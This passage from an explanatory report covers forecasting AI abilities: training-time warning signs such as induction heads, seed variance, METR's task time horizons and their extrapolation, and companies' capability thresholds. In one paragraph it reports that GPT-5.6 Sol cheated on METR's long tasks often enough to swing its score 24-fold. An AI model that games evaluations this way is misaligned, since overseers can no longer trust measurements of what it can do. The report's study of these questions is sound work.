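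During the long middle period, the network contains both methods, and the memorised one still interferes with its answers on new pairs. Training includes weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step. The angle method works with smaller parameters, so weight decay eventually removes the memorised answers.

The internal measures began to change about 8,000 passes before the score did. But nobody could have used them as a warning in that run, because they depended on five frequencies that the researchers had to read off the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the sudden change would come. With enough training examples, performance on old and new pairs improved together, with no delay. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, studies have not shown that the numerical findings from grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

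The same survey describes cases closer to ordinary language models. In one, attention heads that follow grammatical structure formed before the model's scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing these heads delayed the improvement. In another, heads that recall facts formed during a plateau in the model's factual knowledge, which then grew rapidly.

### Why the timing varies

The training settings determine much of the timing. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of passages a model processes before each update of its parameters (B) and the number of tokens in each passage (C). They found that induction heads start to form after about

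574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values in models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. A developer can use this formula before training begins, but it gives the same answer for every run with the same settings.

Such runs can still differ in their random seed, the number from which the software generates the starting parameters and the order of the training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results formed two separate groups, one with high accuracy and one with low. The share of runs that succeeded rose mostly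 gradually as models got larger, but the first successes appeared abruptly when models went from two layers to three. Learning the task therefore required a minimum model size, which was well below the size at which most runs learned it.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a graded measure, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain it. Similar graded measures had made many of the emergent abilities reported across model sizes appear gradual.

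Training a large language model 80 times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen models from Alibaba, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, and trained them further on news articles mixed with MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 models with half a billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because its models did not answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All 80 models with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or better. The experiment is therefore mostly about learning to answer multiple-choice questions at all, rather than learning the subjects they cover.

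Differences between seeds affect what a chart of scores seems to show. Suppose that a run that learns a task scores 90% and a run that doesn't scores 5%:

| Model size | Share of runs that learn the task | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2× | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 4× | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 8× | 80% | 73% | 90% |

No model scores 39%, so the steadily rising average hides the jump that every successful run makes. The most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between the second size and the third, although the chance of success rises by the same amount with each increase in size. Most studies of large models have the budget for only one run per size, and a chart of those runs jumps at whichever size first has a successful run. An average can even fall as models get larger. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found sizes at which average accuracy fell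 because fewer runs succeeded, though the successful runs did no worse.

### Bringing an ability forward

Averaging across training runs can also hide abrupt gains. If ten runs each gain an ability abruptly but at different steps, their average rises gradually. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found such abrupt gains in Pythia models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to finish repeating a string of numbers it had just seen. All ten models learned to do this at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did. Larger models generally learned earlier. In the runs they plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

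To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the ability and replaced the attention pattern of one head at a time with that head's pattern from the next checkpoint, leaving all the parameters unchanged. They then replaced the patterns of the most influential heads together, up to 16 of them. This recovered most of the ability. Apparently, the earlier model could already use the right information, but its heads were not yet attending to the positions that held it.

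Pythia's checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the experiment brought the ability forward by less than 1% of training. The method also requires the later checkpoint, so it can't forecast the ability, but the result suggests that attention patterns are worth monitoring.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on artificial tasks to see why a useful attention pattern can take so long to form. In one task, each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards those three cells, learning began after about 100 steps. They suggest that each head develops separately, so a useful pattern forms sooner in a model with more heads. That would explain why larger Pythia models learned earlier. Aoyama and colleagues saw no effect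 of size, but they measured where heads attend rather than whether the model answers correctly.

### Howe's forecasts for single runs

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) used the previous-token head as a warning sign that a model would learn to copy. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with the same settings but different seeds on an artificial language in which some sequences repeat. A model counted as able to copy once repetition lowered its loss on random sequences by at least 2 in two consecutive checks. A drop of 2 makes the correct token about seven times as probable. The warning was triggered when a first-layer head reached a score of 0.10 for attention to the previous token.

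Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the training steps before copying appeared. The runs learned to copy in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a correlation of 0.977. Howe used half the runs to calculate a forecast range about 300 steps wide, and it contained the true step in all 15 of the other runs.

For comparison, Howe tried a rule that triggers an alarm when the training loss falls below a fixed level, choosing the level in hindsight to get the best results. The rule's correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and in the worst case the alarm came 25 steps after the model had learned to copy.

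### Lead time and false alarms

The loss rule mostly detects an ability as it appears, and a correlation can't show whether a rule is detecting an ability or forecasting it. Lead time alone is no better a test, because an alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead and never misses anything. Its false alarms show up only in runs where the ability never appears.

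Howe therefore created runs in which copying could not develop. Ten of them used the same language with all repetition removed. The previous-token head never formed in these ten runs, so there were no false alarms.

Howe then designed a second language to trigger false alarms. In this language, the next token depends on the previous token as well as the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. The alarm sounded in all ten blocked runs. Howe had also specified a stricter rule in advance, which requires both the previous-token head and the first slight signs of copying at the same check. This rule gave no false alarms in the same ten runs. In ten other runs, where the network did learn to copy, the stricter alarm sounded a median of 1,900 steps ahead.

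Howe's earlier alarm for grokking had looked even better, with a lead of 34,200 steps. But in a confirmation test, it went off in runs that never learned the task. It had largely been detecting changes that Howe had made to the training rather than the approach of the ability.

False alarms matter more when the ability is rare. Suppose a developer monitors 100 possible abilities, of which five will appear. An alarm that catches all five but also sounds for 10% of the others gives five true warnings and nine or ten false ones. Howe's stricter rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 9%.

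Howe also fixed the 975-step rule, with its range, and tested it on new runs. It held in all ten runs of a wider model and in nine of ten with a different language. But halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. The proportion was steadier. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of the time to the ability, which gives

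forecast step = 1.19 × alarm step,

with a range from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. All five runs in a final test, at another new learning rate, fell within the range.

An alarm at step 5,500, however, gives a forecast of steps 6,105 to 7,480, a range nearly as wide as the whole spread of the original 30 runs. Someone who had already seen those runs could forecast almost as well without the alarm. The proportional rule is most useful when the settings are new and nobody knows how long the ability usually takes to appear.

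### What is missing for the largest models

Howe found the same sequence in public models from other developers, all with about a billion parameters or fewer. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a previous-token head after a billion tokens but could not yet copy. But public checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing precisely. All five Pythia models that Howe examined gained the ability to copy at the same checkpoint, as expected, since they share the same settings.

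The method works only if researchers already know which internal change comes before the ability. They know this for copying, because they have studied induction heads in detail, but not for most of the abilities that worry developers, such as planning a cyberattack.

A developer usually trains its largest model only once, so it has no set of 30 runs from which to calculate a range and no blocked runs with which to count false alarms. Ranges from smaller models may not apply, because changing the training settings can alter the timing.

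The amount of warning would also depend on when the ability appears. If the 84% figure held in a 100-day training run, an ability that appeared on day 60 would come with between nine and ten days' warning. Induction heads formed in the first 1% or 2% of training in Olsson and colleagues' large models, which would leave four to eight hours in a run of the same length. Nobody knows whether the figure holds for other abilities or larger models, and Howe has no tested explanation for it.

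According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs comes from researchers who studied a finished model and then looked back through its checkpoints. Howe's tests on new runs are an exception, but they cover only one simple ability. The survey also found no published system that monitors a large training run, intervenes when a measure leaves its permitted range, and checks the result.

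The lack of blocked runs may be the easiest of these gaps to fill. The survey describes a project called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers filtered material related to dangerous biology out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters, to keep the models from learning it. Researchers could also use these models to measure how often an alarm for that knowledge sounds when it shouldn't.

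## Forecasts of AI agents and their dangerous abilities, 2022 to 2026

Researchers know which internal change comes before a model learns to copy, but not which one comes before it can break into a computer network or run a research project. To forecast abilities like these, people mostly look for a trend in tests of finished AI agents, which are models that can use a computer and work through a task in many steps. The forecasts now affect what companies do, because some safeguards take months to prepare and have to be in place before a model becomes dangerous.

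### The time horizon

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed rating each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

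METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. For most of them, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

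1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where h is the 50% horizon and s sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's figures were about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%. Those two points give an s of about 0.6, and the rest of the curve follows from them:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
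|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 99% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The curve is so shallow that, by this formula, someone who needs near-certain success can delegate only very short tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

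A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of a given length, and can hide large differences between them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extrapolating to a month's work

In the original data, the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of 228 tasks, up from 170, and gives new doubling times:

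| Models released | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. With the new set, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. (The figure since 2019 hardly changed partly because METR kept the old results for the earliest models.)

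A working month is about 14 times Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, or 3.8 doublings. From its 80% horizon the distance is 7.2 doublings. Counting from February 2026, a model would reach month-long tasks on these dates:

| Success rate | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| 80% | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. At the faster rate, this uncertainty alone puts the first date anywhere from June 2026 to April 2027.

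Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, the next model to extend the trend, to selected organisations in April 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more. The fast trend predicted about 19 hours for that month and the slow one about 15, so the estimate could not show which rate was right.

### A ruler that is too short

METR warns that its 2026 task set gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimated times for the others.

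With so few hard tasks, small decisions about scoring can greatly change the result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The second figure is about 24 times the first, a difference equal to over a year of progress at the fast rate and about two and a half years at the slow one.

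Even a statistical correction can change the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By the crossing-date formula, that would shift a forecast by about three and a half months at the fast rate and eight months at the slow one. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test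 for this without more data from METR.

A doubling of the time horizon may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI take any smooth shape. The resulting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the historical growth came from crossing this easy stretch, and forecasters who extend the trend shouldn't expect that to happen again.

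### From task length to automated coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has built a model on this trend. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The model's first milestone is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

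Turning the trend into a date requires an estimate of the 80% time horizon at which AI could replace the engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate from three years of work to one in April 2026 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, citing METR's new version and the latest models. His median date for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland shortened his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

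A simplified calculation shows how much each assumption matters. Every row below starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026 and assumes a 2,000-hour working year. The last column also assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which is an invented figure.

| Requirement | Current doubling time | Date, constant doubling | Date, each doubling 10% shorter |
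|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | September 2031 | June 2029 |
| 1 year | 5.5 months | January 2031 | March 2029 |
| 3 years | 4 months | March 2030 | July 2028 |
| 1 year | 4 months | September 2029 | May 2028 |

If the doubling time is constant, the new estimate of it alone brings the date forward by 18 months, and the new requirement alone by 8 months. The doubling time has more effect because an error in it is repeated in each of 11 or 12 doublings, while a threefold error in the requirement changes the number of doublings by only 1.6.

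The assumption in the last column matters about as much as the other two together. The AI Futures Project's model is more elaborate, but it also lets growth speed up, partly because better AI helps to build its successors. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months, so the horizon would exceed any length by June 2029. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, since frictions in real systems usually slow it long before it becomes infinite. METR also found that a constant doubling time fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve of this kind did, though most of the recent models did not yet exist.

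Kokotajlo checked the new date against *AI 2027*, a scenario his group published in April 2025, and found that events had moved about 65% as fast as the scenario. The scenario had placed automated coding in early 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, it would take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028.

### Whether a long task is a different kind of task

METR's tasks have clear goals and answers that a program can check, but a month of real work usually doesn't. It also requires deciding what is worth doing, noticing when a plan has failed and working with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the whole piece of work rather than whether it passed automatic tests.

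In November 2026, METR updated its time horizon plot in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

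A counterargument is that the skills an agent needs for a project of several weeks should mostly carry over to one of several months, so the trend may become steeper as tasks get longer. Such carry-over seems plausible for planning and tracking progress, but less so for judgement, which an agent can lack on tasks of any length.

Evidence from other fields partly supports both sides. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is a hundred times shorter than the one for software, it is 6.6 doublings behind, which is 19 months at the fast rate and three and a half years at the slow one. AI can't do a job that requires several such abilities until the slowest to develop is available, just as online video depended on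 broadband.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Participants estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Early that year, Paul Christiano had recorded a forecast of about 8% and Eliezer Yudkowsky one of 16% or more.

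In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. One event can't show who forecasts better in general, but the superforecasters had also given low odds to the results on three AI benchmarks in the same tournament. Across all four questions, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. In a contest that Jacob Steinhardt organised in 2021, the median forecast for the best score on a set of competition mathematics problems in June 2022 was 13%, and the actual score was 50%.

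Forecasts for research mathematics missed by much more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their median estimate was that AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. Genewein and colleagues list two results from 2026 that fit this description. One is a proof that the equations of fluid flow, the subject of a Millennium problem, can break down in finite time under an external force. The other is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups.

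Some errors have been in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of a little over two hours.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and Mythos Preview passed 15 by the spring, so the forecast was probably too low. But scoring it requires a measure that still works at the end of the year, and METR's tasks can't distinguish 24 hours from 40.

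### Two departures from trend

Mythos Preview drew attention mainly for its skill at hacking. "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (Epoch AI, June 2026), a review of the public evidence, estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. AI Impacts would not have counted a seven-month lead, because its studies counted jumps of ten years or more. The lead matters more to a hospital or a bank, because an ability that doubles every four months grows more than threefold in seven months.

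Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale and is modelled on an index by Epoch AI, showed something similar. The company's models had been gaining 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, putting it about five months ahead. The next model, Opus 4.7, was less capable and scored almost exactly on the old trend. A single model above a trend may only mean that the developer built an unusually large one, so it took several more models to show whether the trend had become steeper.

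METR looked for such a change with access to Anthropic's internal data, spending eleven weeks on the work and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up AI research there. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

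The figure depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

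Even so, a doubling was much more than some close observers had expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who did not work on the assessment, estimates how much more. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute contributes c and algorithms contribute a to the growth rate, then doubling the total c + a with no change in c requires algorithms to contribute 2a + c, which is

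2 + c/a

times as much as before. That is 3 if the two contributions were equal and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, multiplying the output by 3 with no extra experiments takes 3², or 9, times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in the speed-up and gets a range of about 4 to 9. She then raises it to perhaps 10, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12. Self-reports of this kind are poor evidence, and the model behind her estimate is very simple, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

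### Thresholds that require action in advance

Large AI developers have written policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. A model with High ability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical ability needs them during development as well. One sign of the Critical level for self-improvement is that, for several months in a row, AI lets the company make a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and includes one for AI that has substantially accelerated AI development compared with historical rates.

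A model may pass a threshold between tests, so the early policies set both a testing interval and a safety margin in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing at every fourfold increase, with warning levels at one-sixth of the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test, and the company finds out only after effective compute has grown almost fourfold. Effective compute can then grow by a further factor of only about 1.5 (6/4) before the model reaches the dangerous level.

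How long that lasts depends on the rate of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that effective compute grows tenfold a year. If progress doubled in speed, it would grow a hundredfold:

| Increase in effective compute | Time at 10 times a year | Time at 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (Anthropic's remaining margin, 2023) | 2.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 2 times (OpenAI's testing interval, 2023) | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
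| 4 times (Anthropic's testing interval, 2023) | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 6 times (Google DeepMind's testing interval, 2024) | 9.3 months | 4.7 months |

The three companies have since rewritten these policies, but the arithmetic applies to any of them. A fixed calendar interval between tests would work less well when progress speeds up. Six months covers a 3.2-fold increase at the slower rate and a tenfold increase at the faster one, which exceeds the sixfold margin. The tests also take time, and METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon.

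Forecasts from smaller models, such as those made with hinted scaling laws, could in principle give a longer warning, and European rules now call for similar forecasts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company has to explain its assumptions. The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests.

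The AI Act also contains a simpler threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risks, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. Developers plan their training compute, so it is easy to predict when a model will cross this threshold. It is much harder to predict when a model will be able to help with a cyberattack, which is the ability the law is meant to address.

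### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and objected that its argument missed the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for such an acceleration. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

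In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

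In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment came out on 5 November, and the next day Cotra argued that the company had already crossed it. In its amended S-1 of 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had seen current models do.

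METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model, before its release and found it substantially better than earlier models at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Including expected progress makes sense because a growth rate takes time to measure. If progress suddenly doubles in speed and the company compares the past 12 months with the earlier rate, the measured speedup is 1.25 times after three months, 1.5 times after six, and 2 times only after a full year. By then the company has made progress that would have taken two years at the old rate. A company that expects the fast rate to continue can act much sooner, but it then relies on its own forecast, which outsiders can't check because they have never seen the models.

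### Declaring too early or too late

If a company declares too early that it has reached a threshold, it spends money on security it doesn't yet need, and its filters block harmless requests. It may also lose customers to a less careful competitor. After several false alarms, staff and regulators may stop taking the declarations seriously.

Two companies have strengthened protections before establishing that their models needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, mainly against misuse for biological and other weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI did much the same for its ChatGPT agent, without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

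Declaring too late that a model has crossed a threshold can do irreversible damage. For example, a company can't recall a model's parameters after thieves have copied them. In the case of faster AI research, outsiders may also not notice the delay, because the company uses the model internally before the public learns it exists.

A simple rule shows how the two kinds of mistake bear on the decision. Let p be the probability that the company has crossed the threshold, E the cost of declaring it wrongly and L the cost of failing to declare it. Declaring is the better choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × E, that is, when

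p > E / (E + L).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should declare the threshold crossed once that is 50% likely. If being late is nine times as bad, it should declare at 10%. METR estimated the acceleration at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that interval is accurate, and ignoring the differences between METR's baseline and Anthropic's, there was roughly a 40% chance that the acceleration exceeded 2. Anthropic could therefore have had good reason to declare the threshold crossed in August even if "not yet by a factor of 2" was the best single guess.
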